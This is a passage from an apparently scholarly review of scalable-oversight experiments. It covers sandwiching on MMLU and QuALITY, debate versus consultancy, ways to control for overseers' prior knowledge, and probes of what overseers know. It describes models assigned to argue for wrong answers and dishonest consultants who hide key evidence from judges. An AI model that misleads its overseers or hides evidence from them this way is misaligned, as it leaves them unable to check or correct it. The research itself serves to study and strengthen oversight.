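The message counts also fit poorly with participants strictly following the strategy. Someone who answers from memory or accepts the model's first reply sends at most one message, but participants averaged more than four even on questions they answered correctly. They also reset the conversation an average of twice per MMLU question. Most of them evidently did more than the strategy requires, though the extra questions may not have changed their answers.

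One of the MMLU transcripts that Bowman and colleagues picked at random shows how hard it is to tell whether prior knowledge helped. The participant had to name the kind of restriction created when a farmer sold land under a deed requiring any later lots to be at least two acres and contain only single-family homes. Over three separate conversations, the participant asked for definitions of the legal terms and twice asked the model to choose between them. It correctly chose "negative covenant" both times. The exchange was long and careful, with eight messages, but accepting the model's first choice would have given the same result. The transcript doesn't show whether the participant recognised the answer, judged it from the definitions or was reassured because the model gave it twice.

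### Why QuALITY is better evidence of oversight

On QuALITY, participants could check the model's replies against the text. They asked the model for quotations and searched the text to see whether these were real, or looked up distinctive words from its replies, such as "radium gun", and read the surrounding passage. This is closer to the goal of scalable oversight, because the model points to evidence that a person couldn't have found in the time available and the person verifies it.

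In one of the sampled conversations, the participant had to say what had gone wrong after a space patrolman called Dennis spent a night in a pleasure palace. Some of the options combined several claims, including that a Martian mugged him and that he lost his girlfriend. The participant asked the model about these claims one by one. When asked whether Dennis was ever mugged, the model answered yes but then described a space battle. The participant didn't accept this answer and correctly chose the option with the lost girlfriend. The model's other replies supported that option, so the participant could choose it without knowing the story, by checking whether each reply supported the claim.

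The absence of a link between message count and accuracy on QuALITY is harder to interpret. Questions about stories also vary in difficulty, so if difficulty alone explained the MMLU result, one might expect at least a weak link here too. Its absence is a point in favour of Recchia and colleagues. However, the time limit stopped uncertain participants from asking as many questions as they wanted, so the number of messages may reflect how fast participants typed more than how unsure they were. In the original data, the number of messages did vary about as much as on MMLU, so the limit did not simply force everyone into conversations of the same length.

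Combining participants' answers also had different effects on the two tasks. Bowman and colleagues merged the four participants' answers to each question, giving more weight to confident ones. On MMLU, this improved the participants' unaided accuracy by almost nine points but their aided accuracy by less than three. This would be expected if people who didn't know an answer accepted the same mistake from the model, because voting can't correct an error that everyone shares. On QuALITY, voting added little to the unaided scores but nine points to the aided ones, perhaps because participants got different evidence from the same model.

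However, a confidence-weighted vote also works better when people's confidence matches their accuracy. Participants were best calibrated in the two cases with large gains, unaided MMLU and aided QuALITY. Calibration would explain the voting results without deference, and with 100 questions per condition, some of the differences may also be noise.

Participants sometimes deferred to the model when they shouldn't have, as the question about leadership styles showed. With the model's help, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but was wrong on about 16 of those 84. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their protocol was not reliable enough for high-stakes use and presented the experiment mainly as a demonstration that sandwiching could be studied at all.

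### How strongly the reanalysis supports its conclusion

Recchia and colleagues came to describe their result more cautiously. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, and in nearly the same words on the conference website in January 2026, they "find" that evaluators' knowledge of things the models didn't know likely contributed to the earlier success. In the abstract published in March 2026, they "suggest" that the answer-or-defer strategy likely contributed. The change is mostly one of emphasis, since both versions include the word "likely" and the main text of the preprint was already careful.

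The explanation also shifted slightly, from what participants knew to what they did. This fits the evidence better, because the transcripts record behaviour and nobody measured knowledge. But a short conversation is only indirect evidence of the strategy. In the body of the published paper, Recchia and colleagues say that the strategy may explain *some* of the gains on MMLU, and they don't extend this claim to QuALITY, where the model helped participants most. Their own experiments used questions that participants probably couldn't answer unaided and found no advantage over the model alone, but they also differed from the first experiment in ways other than participants' knowledge.

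The published conclusion is that the earlier success "did not necessarily arise from critical assessment of model outputs". This is hard to dispute for MMLU, since participants could have reached the same score by answering from memory and deferring to the model. Whether they did depends on what each participant knew before opening the chat, which the experiment did not record.

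## Can the choice of questions and participants remove the advantage?

An experimenter who can't tell what overseers know about each question can try to make sure they know very little. She can leave them too little time to read the source material or hide it completely. She can ask about subjects they have never studied, turn away anyone who seems well informed, or use a weak AI model as the overseer. She makes these choices before collecting any answers, so they need no extra measurements. But they also change the task, and some make it harder for overseers both to know an answer and to check it.

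### Limiting the time with a text

The QuALITY stories are useful for this purpose because few people have read them and the answer to every question is in the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three short extracts from the story. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers with the story open.

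Judges who saw only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Adding the extracts raised this to 72% to 74%, and also adding the arguments lowered it to 68% to 72%.

Each writer had argued without seeing the other side, so judges may have needed rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes per decision. Judges who read both rounds were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the extracts and the story, a difference that was not statistically significant.

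A time limit is a poor control for prior knowledge, because remembering an answer takes only a few seconds. It restricts only what people can find out during the experiment, and it also limits how carefully they can check an argument. In a pilot for the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Judges with arguments did about equally well under all three, and the extra time helped most when judges had only the story to search.

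People also differ in how much they can find in 90 seconds. Workers who did well with the story alone tended to do well with arguments too (correlation 0.43), and Parrish and colleagues suspect that some were better at working out which words to search for. A fast reader, like someone who already knows the answer, can correct a model's mistake without help.

The one-turn experiment had no reported check on whether judges already knew a story. This probably matters little, because each worker alternated between the three conditions in random order, and knowing some stories would have raised accuracy in all three. But it is hard to tell whether debate failed or the judges didn't need it. Michael and colleagues suspected that judges could learn so much by skimming that they paid little attention to the arguments.

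### Hiding the text

Michael and colleagues therefore let judges see only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could read the story and quote up to 250 characters of it in each turn, and an average debate revealed 3.5% of it. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that judges could trust them. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

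When people served as debaters and consultants, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in assigned consultancy (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 filled those roles, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and was bad at defending wrong answers.

Judges answered only one question about each story, so nothing they learned about a story in one debate could help them in another. They also gave a probability for each answer before reading any arguments. These probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. This is better evidence that judges didn't know the answers than an average accuracy of 50% would be, because people with some correct and some mistaken beliefs could also average 50% but wouldn't report probabilities near 50%.

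The check isn't perfect. Judges earned nothing for an accurate first estimate, so some may have entered 50% without thinking much. Someone who read the story years ago might also recognise it only when a debater quotes it.

Models raise a similar problem because GPT-4 had probably seen the stories in training. This is harmless when GPT-4 is a debater, because debaters are supposed to know the story, but a model judge could answer from memory and ignore the debate. Michael and colleagues avoided this by using only human judges.

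Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used models as debaters and tested both human and model judges. In a baseline where they saw only the question and the two answers, model judges were right 48% of the time, which is about chance, so there was no sign that they recalled the stories. As with people, a quotation might still have prompted them to recall something that the question alone did not.

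Human judges scored 60% on the same baseline. After correcting for guessing, this would mean they knew a fifth of the answers, which seems implausible for science-fiction stories mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. Perhaps some of the wrong options sounded less likely. The 60% may also be partly noise, because it comes from a separate run with only 24 questions. Its margin of error is between about 4 and 20 percentage points, depending on how much the judges agreed.

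| Experiment | Judges' access to the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 72–74% (extracts only) | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Five minutes | 74.8% (extracts only) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 74% (assigned consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 60% (question only), 78% (assigned consultancy) | 88% |
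| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Quotations only | 48% (question only), 54% (assigned consultancy) | 76% |

Hiding the text comes close to removing the knowledge advantage, but it uses up questions quickly. Human judges couldn't see the same story twice, and Khan and colleagues were left with 200 usable questions after filtering. They kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the text. This makes the answer key reliable, but it also limits the experiment to questions that anyone can settle by reading the whole text, which may not be true of the questions scalable oversight is meant for.

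### Do judges check better, or just see better evidence?

A judge who can't see the story will benefit from any protocol that shows them the right paragraph. The main objection to hidden-text experiments is that debate may have succeeded only by showing judges such paragraphs, without helping them evaluate arguments.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that comparing debate with an unaided judge is unfair when the text is hidden, because the unaided judge has less information. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised human accuracy by 28 points over the question-only baseline, but assigned consultancy also raised it by 18 points.

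Several other results support the objection. The extracts in the one-turn experiment helped judges who could already open the story, while the arguments did not. Khan and colleagues tested model judges on debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, because arguments made it easier to defend a wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they mostly relied on the quotations.

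The benefit of debate also shrinks when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, and on nine of them it did worse than a single model with ordinary prompting. Claude 2, a weaker judge, gained nothing from GPT-4's debates either. Kenton and colleagues later found that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on tasks without this information gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* concludes from this line of work that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence.

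However, the amount of evidence can't have been what mattered. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, but their judges were less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, although they saw different amounts of material.

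What consultants omit seems to matter more. In 52% of the consultancies that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would have had a strong reason to quote it. So debate may retrieve evidence better than consultancy because it includes an opponent, even if the judge's task is easy once the evidence is quoted.

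It is less clear whether the opponents need to answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also tested a "double consultancy", in which the judge sees a separate case for each answer but no rebuttals. Judges were right on 82.2% of easy questions and 62.0% of hard ones with double consultancy, compared with 82.5% and 65.7% with debate, and 73.5% and 56.7% with a single consultant. Most of debate's improvement over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides.

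Defenders of hidden-text experiments can reply that debate is partly meant to bring evidence to the judge. The first experiments in Irving and colleagues' original proposal had debaters reveal information about an image to a judge who could not see enough of it to classify it alone. Someone overseeing an AI system that has read the whole scientific literature would be in a similar position. The decisive result may be in a paper that she could understand but would never have found. A protocol that reliably showed her that result would be valuable, even if she needed no unusual skill to see what follows from it.

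This is a good reply only when a short piece of evidence can settle the question and the judge can trust that evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. They add that stronger models may know things that they can't easily cite. The debaters' only advantage in these experiments was access to the text, so the judge could understand a quoted paragraph as well as they could. A judge may not be able to understand a superhuman model's reasoning as well as the model does.

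To find out whether debate also helps with reasoning, the judge has to see the whole problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with open consultancy, debate improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of models by 7 to 16 points. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.)

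The judges improved mainly at recognizing wrong solutions. On a programming problem, for example, the critic might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge could check it. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. Those judges also checked less after a critic had spoken, taking its disagreement as evidence in itself. So debate can help when nothing is hidden from the judge, at least for model judges, but the critic has to notice something the judge would miss and the judge has to check it.

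### Asking specialist questions

Another way to keep overseers from knowing the answers is to choose subjects they have never studied. Recchia and colleagues, for example, later used questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. But it is hard to show that these overseers can't answer, because people pick up facts from many sources and can look things up if they have internet access during the experiment.

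Rein and colleagues built this check into GPQA, a test they released in 2023 with 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field tried to answer the questions with unrestricted web access. They spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect.

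After correcting for guessing, the outsiders' 34% on GPQA corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, including anything they found online. Participants in the first sandwiching experiment knew about 43% of the answers on MMLU. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of questions and its errors are independent of what the overseer knows. An overseer who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest would then score about 13 points higher than the model on the MMLU questions, but fewer than 4 points higher on GPQA. Difficult questions therefore greatly reduce the knowledge advantage but don't remove it.

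Researchers often use GPQA Diamond, a smaller version made up of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Requiring both experts to be correct makes the answer key more trustworthy, but choosing questions because certain people failed them creates a selection effect. Some of those people guessed and were unlucky, so a new group of outsiders should do somewhat better on the same questions.

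With only a few checkers per question, such a filter also keeps many questions that some outsiders can answer. Suppose three outsiders try each four-option question, and it stays in the test if at least two of them are wrong. A question will stay in 84% of the time if no outsider knows the answer and all of them guess, and 32% of the time if half of all outsiders know it and the rest guess. The filter also favours questions with a tempting wrong answer, so overseers may start with a mistaken belief instead of no belief.

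Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public were likely to know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Judges' general beliefs about a topic, such as supersonic aircraft, could still mislead them.

Specialist questions can also make arguments impossible for overseers to follow. An overseer who has never studied chemistry may not be able to tell a valid step in a synthesis from an invalid one, however clearly the debaters explain it. If debate fails in such an experiment, it may be because the overseers lacked the background to use it. The debaters may also know too little about the subject. When Khan and colleagues informally tried debates on GPQA, they found that the models of the time lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive argument.

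Better models solve that problem, but they make too few mistakes, and an experiment on oversight needs a model that makes some. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looked for tests whose answers a computer could verify and reports that most either were saturated (models already got nearly everything right) or had unreliable answer keys. As researchers move to harder questions, fewer experts can confirm the answers, and some of the model's apparent errors will be errors in the answer key.

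### Screening participants

Experimenters can also keep the same questions and select participants who are unlikely to know the subject. The simplest way is to ask about experience and exclude anyone with a relevant degree or job. This removes people with systematic knowledge of the subject, but someone without a medical degree may still know about a disease that runs in her family.

A test measures knowledge more directly, but a short one often misclassifies people. Suppose applicants answer 20 questions with four options each, and the experimenter accepts only those who get 10 or fewer right. Someone who knows 8 of the answers and guesses the rest will be accepted about 39% of the time. Even a perfect test would measure only how much a person knows overall, not whether she knows the answers to the questions that the model gets wrong.

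In the QuALITY experiments, researchers mostly screened for capable judges, which is the opposite of choosing participants to remove the advantage. For the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues required at least 90% on a short reading test, which 249 of 400 applicants achieved. After a pilot for the two-turn experiment, they kept the half of the 32 judges who answered best once they could open the story. This probably favoured people who were good at finding answers in a text without help, who would have the least use for a debate.

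Excluding people who do well alone makes assistance look more useful, as happened when Bowman and colleagues dropped two participants. The remaining participants may also hold more mistaken beliefs, or may have happened to score below their usual level on the screening test. Both kinds of people can improve in the main experiment even if the protocol has no effect.

The choice of questions and participants can affect the results as much as the protocol does. When Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by accuracy in debates between people, everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, compared with an overall average of 84%. The top two made no mistakes in 36 debates. If only the better judges had taken part, accuracy in debate would have been much higher, though accuracy in consultancy might have been too.

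Khan and colleagues tried to select good judges without using the answer key. After a training phase, they kept 21 of 30 people based on how well they explained their decisions and how often they agreed with one another. An overseer of a superhuman model would have no answer key either, so this is a more realistic way to choose people. But agreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because people can make the same mistake.

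None of these tests separates knowledge from the ability to judge arguments, which Irving and Askell hoped to find in overseers. An experimenter could look for people who know little about the experiment's subject but judge arguments well on an unrelated subject.

### Using weaker models instead of people

*Artificial sandwiching* replaces the non-expert human with a deliberately limited model. It's fast and cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from models, compared with 507 from people. Models also retain nothing from earlier sessions, so Khan and colleagues could reuse the same questions with model judges, while their human judges needed new stories each time.

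Researchers can put the judge at a disadvantage by picking a smaller or older model, hiding a text from it, or not letting it reason step by step. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to some of the models that argued about school mathematics problems, but not to the judge. Such gaps are easy to control, but they may be narrower than the gap between a person and a superhuman system, because those two would probably differ in many ways at once.

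A weak model may still be able to answer the questions without help. Two of the model judges that Carro and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, were right about 85% of the time before the debate when given no instructions about what to believe. That was about twice as often as the human judges. After the correction for guessing, the models could answer about 70% of the questions, even though the topics were chosen because the public was unlikely to know them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance.

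The judge's own knowledge matters more when the debater lacks it. In the logic experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The judge's own solutions could therefore correct the debater on at most 12.5% of the puzzles. In one of the programming experiments, the debater solved 73.7% of the problems and the judge solved 65.2%, so the judge could in principle have corrected the debater on all 26.3% of the problems it got wrong. The real figures are probably much lower, because related models tend to fail on the same problems.

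A weak model rarely knows anything that a stronger model doesn't, so using it as the judge seems like a good way to control for knowledge advantage. But if the judge knows nothing extra and the stronger model is trying to answer correctly, the judge can usually do no better than accept every answer. Researchers often avoid this problem by assigning the stronger model wrong answers to defend, so the judge faces deliberate advocacy instead of the stronger model's own mistakes.

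Models also judge differently from people. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges preferred longer arguments and were overconfident, while human judges were underconfident. Some of the weaker model judges often changed their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. In debates about the same stories, people were right 88% of the time and models 76%, even though the models had done no worse than chance without the debate.

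Debate helped both human and model judges in that experiment. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, it helped the human judges, but most of the model judges showed no comparable gain and some got worse. An experimenter who had tested only models might have abandoned a protocol that helps people.

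## How can researchers measure what an overseer knows about each question?

Even with obscure questions and uninformed participants, some overseers will know some of the answers. To find out which, researchers have to measure what each person knows about each question. Such a measurement is a *knowledge probe*.

Researchers usually probe what an overseer knows before showing them anything from the model. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that recording a person's own prediction lets researchers compare the final result with what the person alone, the AI alone, or the best combination of the two would have achieved. Seeing the model's answer first would also affect whether people admit they don't know. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer any question, and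 AI advice made them less willing to do so even when the advice was wrong.

### Why one choice between two options is a weak probe

The simplest probe is to show the overseer the question and its options and ask which answer is right. Suppose she gets 55 of 100 two-option questions right. The correction for guessing implies that she knew 10 answers and guessed the other 90, getting 45 of those right. By this estimate, she knew only 10 of the 55 answers she got right, or 18%.

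With four options, the same score would imply that the overseer knew 40 answers, so 73% of the correct answers would come from knowledge. Debates usually have two options because they have two debaters, but researchers could offer four options in the probe and have the debaters argue for two of them.

Suppose an overseer is uninformed on 90 of 100 questions but answers 55 correctly, partly by lucky guesses. If researchers counted all 55 correct answers as knowledge, they would exclude half of the 90 questions on which she was uninformed. Her 45 wrong answers are ambiguous too, because some may be mistaken beliefs and others unlucky guesses.

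An average score can hide both knowledge and mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked 90 students 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students were right 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But accuracy ranged from 19% on a question about a canoe to 88% on one about a lottery. If every student had guessed, accuracy would have been within about ten points of 50% on about 19 in 20 questions, but it was between 38% and 58% on only half of them. Many students evidently knew the answers to some questions and shared a misconception about others.

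### Asking for a probability

Researchers can learn much more about what an overseer knows if the overseer also says how likely each answer is to be right. Someone who puts 95% on the right answer probably knew it, someone at 50% was guessing, and someone at 5% had a mistaken belief. Michael and colleagues asked for such probabilities in their debates about hidden stories. Recchia and colleagues collected them both before and after participants talked to the model, along with a separate rating of confidence.

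The wording of a confidence scale affects how the answers can be interpreted. On a two-option question, a guess has a 50% chance of being right. But Carro and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"), and someone guessing might reasonably enter either 0 or 50. The students in the canoe and lottery study reported an average confidence of 64%. Jones and colleagues treat 0% on their scale as entirely unsure. On that reading, 64% would mean an 82% chance of being right. Even if the students meant 64% as a probability, they were overconfident by 17 points.

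Researchers can discourage participants from entering 50% without thinking by paying them with a scoring rule, a formula under which an honest probability earns the most on average. One such rule pays £1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Someone who believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right then expects to earn 76p for entering 60%, 75p for entering 50% and 60p for entering 100%. This discourages exaggeration, but the person expects only a penny more for working out that the probability is 60% than for entering 50% without thinking.

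Although confidence ratings are imperfect, they help predict what people will do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to an AI's differing answer, though this comes from an exploratory analysis of only 27 people.

Confidence may also show how well someone can check an argument. After the initial 30 questions, participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues discussed five of them with a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The first conversation was about a question the participant felt very sure about. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% of participants if it argued for the truth and 57% if it argued for a falsehood. On the questions where participants were least sure, arguing for the truth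 gave the model no such advantage. Jones and colleagues think people knew too little about those questions to notice what was false.

Participants' first answers were right about half the time on both kinds of question, so a probe that recorded only their choices would have missed the difference. However, the result is not entirely stable. In a third experiment, true arguments had little advantage in the first conversation but a large one over the first four.

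The same experiment shows that people don't always act on what they know. Its last question was the one each participant had already answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The model generated arguments for the wrong answer, and between 38% and 48% of the participants who had received no feedback on earlier questions changed their minds. An answer-or-defer overseer would have kept all of the original correct answers. A probe taken beforehand therefore measures how much prior knowledge *could* have contributed to the final accuracy, which may be more than it actually contributed.

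### Recall and reasons

Overseers make far fewer lucky guesses if they have to answer before the options appear. For example, one question in the first sandwiching experiment asked for the legal name of a restriction in a deed, and hardly anyone would write "negative covenant" by luck.

A participant might fail to recall an answer but still recognise it in a list. A free-recall probe would record that she didn't know it, although she could have corrected the model's mistake without help. Free recall therefore tends to underestimate knowledge, while counting every correct multiple-choice answer overestimates it. Researchers can get both estimates from the same person by asking for recall first and then showing the options.

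Free answers also need scoring, preferably by someone who doesn't know what the participant decided later. Some questions make no sense without their options. For example, Carro and colleagues asked people which of two detailed statements about a technology was true, and nobody could recall the true statement before reading it.

Researchers can also ask the overseer why she chose her answer. "We covered this study in my psychology course" is good evidence that she knew it, while "it sounded right" suggests that she didn't. Researchers can underestimate her knowledge this way, because people remember facts without remembering where they learned them, or overestimate it, because a guesser can make up a plausible explanation.

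While writing an explanation, an overseer may work out an answer that she wouldn't otherwise have had. Several experiments, including those by Jones and colleagues, have asked for reasons only at the end. By then participants can repeat the model's arguments, so their explanations are useful for studying how they decided but not for finding out what they knew beforehand.

### Asking other people, or asking afterwards

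Researchers can estimate what overseers know without questioning them by giving the same questions to a similar group of people who get no help. Kenton and colleagues used this kind of baseline for their model judges, having them answer some questions directly, without a debate or a consultant. The 90 students who answered the canoe and lottery questions served a similar purpose. They came from the same pool as the participants in the first three experiments and had nearly the same accuracy, 47% compared with 49% in each of the first two experiments.

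An unaided group shows how many people know an answer, but not which people. If 40% of the group know it, researchers can't tell whether a particular overseer remembered the answer or worked it out during the debate. The method is most useful for questions whose answers almost nobody or almost everybody knows.

Estimating how many people know each answer also takes a lot of people. If 8 out of 30 answer a four-option question correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Everyone could be guessing, or a quarter of people could know the answer. Even 30 answers per question would mean collecting 3,000 answers for 100 questions.

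Overseers may misreport what they already knew if researchers ask them only at the end, although this would be much easier. People who have learned how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it, an effect called hindsight bias. After reading three rounds of arguments, an overseer may sincerely believe that she knew the answer all along, even if the model persuaded her of a false one.

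Questions asked after the debate work better when they are about events. An overseer can say whether she has taken a course on the subject, or whether she recognised a story when a debater quoted it. A probe before the debate would not detect that recognition.

### What asking first does to the overseer

An overseer who has committed to an answer may read what follows differently. She might stick to her answer or defend it, or she might think harder about the question than she would have otherwise. In each case, the probe changes the result the researchers wanted to explain.

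Research on advice shows how strongly people hold on to their own estimates. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees someone else's estimate and may then revise her own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advice that seemed poor, 37% towards neutral advice and 48% towards advice that seemed good. Someone who first guessed 100 and then received neutral advice of 200 would typically settle on about 137, even though the average of two equally good estimates would be 150.

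This may happen because people adjust too little from their starting point. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes another possible cause, which is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. If that is the main cause, the problem should be smaller in a debate, where both sides give reasons. But these experiments can't show the effect of asking first, because everyone was asked first.

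In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-ray images of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's assessments from the start, and the other eight had to record their own diagnosis before seeing any. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its assessments from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

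Answering first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that experts seldom disagree about, it lowered their accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. They revised their diagnosis in only 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. The study had 19 participants, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues also describe three earlier experiments with non-experts. One found that asking first slightly improved performance, one found no difference, and one found that it reduced reliance on bad advice.

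There is less evidence that people think harder when they answer first. The radiologists who answered first spent no more time on each image (a median of 139 seconds, compared with 152). In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 adults in three groups practised checking health claims. One group used an AI system that showed its answer first, and another used one that showed the evidence first. These two groups also differed in whether people first committed to their own judgment. About a week later, the evidence-first group was no better than the answer-first group at judging new claims without AI. However, the groups differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of committing to a judgment, and the study tested for lasting benefits rather than extra effort at the time.

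Some people may keep a first answer because changing it looks bad. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise their answer when an AI system disagreed with it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Making them more concerned about their image reduced how often they followed the AI by 4.5 percentage points, and the answers they kept instead were right only about a quarter of the time. Researchers could reduce this pressure by telling overseers that nobody will judge them for changing their minds.

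Asking overseers for an answer first may still distort a comparison between two protocols, even if everyone answers first in both. In a debate, one debater always defends the overseer's first answer. An assigned consultant defends it only about half the time, and otherwise the overseer hears only from someone who says she was wrong. If people dislike backing down, asking first could affect consultancy and debate by different amounts.

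### Asking only a random half

Researchers can measure the effect of a probe by giving it to a random half of the participants. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed this in 1949 for experiments that test people before and after a treatment. In his four-group design, one group gets both the initial test and the treatment, one gets only the test, one gets only the treatment, and one gets neither. The table adapts this design to a comparison of debate and consultancy, with invented figures for final accuracy.

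| | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered first | 68% | 60% | 8 points |
| Did not answer first | 74% | 60% | 14 points |

Here, asking people for an answer before the debate made debate look six points less effective than it was. The bottom row gives the effect of debate without this interference, and the top row shows what people knew beforehand and which answers they changed. Because the people who answered first were chosen at random, those in the bottom row should have known about as much on average.

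Splitting the sample requires many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 68% and 74%, researchers would need about 900 independent judgments in each of the two debate groups. Showing that the probe affects debate more than consultancy would take even more. With 100 judgments per group, they could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. A split sample of ordinary size can therefore rule out a very large effect of asking first, but not one as big as the benefit many protocols offer.

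In a cheaper version, each person gives a first answer on a random half of their questions, so researchers can compare the two halves for the same person. However, people who have given several first answers may start silently forming them on the remaining questions too.

### What first answers revealed about debate

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, participants first chose between two general statements about a technology, for example about whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then between two specific statements on a subtopic. After the debate or consultancy, they chose between the specific statements again. Each person judged only one exchange, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

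The 507 judgments include those from two groups who later discussed the question with other people or with two language models. Before those discussions, each participant read a debate alone and answered again, so researchers can measure the effect of a debate in three groups.

| Group | Participants | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
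| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Assigned consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but the other two gains from debate are not. Overall, the 324 people who read a debate gained about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, and the group that started lowest gained the most.

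Everyone gave their first answers before any exchange, so the protocol can't have caused the low start of 41.3%. A fifth group, which answered about a different subtopic after the debate, also started at about 51%. The low start was therefore probably due in part to chance, so some regression to the mean is likely. The groups may also have differed in other ways, since they took separate surveys with different average pay (£11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the debate-only group).

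Changes in individual answers make the comparison with consultancy clearer. Among the debate-only judges, 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it, and 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong one corrected it. Consultancy judges changed their minds often, but they were about as likely to abandon a right answer (18 of 41) as to correct a wrong one (16 of 39).

If the consultancy judges had started at 41.3% and switched at those rates, they would have finished at about 47%, roughly ten points below the debate judges. That ten-point gap is a fairer estimate of debate's advantage than the 19-point difference in how much the two groups' accuracy changed, because people who start with more wrong answers have more to correct.

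Judges who start below chance can also improve just by switching to guessing. Among the 45 debate-only judges who held the false general belief, only 9 chose the right specific statement at first, as one would expect if 27 had a mistaken belief about the specific question and the other 18 guessed. After the debate, 20 of the 45 (44%) were right. If the debate had merely made the misinformed judges give up their belief and guess, about 50% of the group would have been right, so the improvement doesn't show that they could recognise the truth. However, the judges didn't report feeling less sure, and their average confidence rose from 61 to 70.

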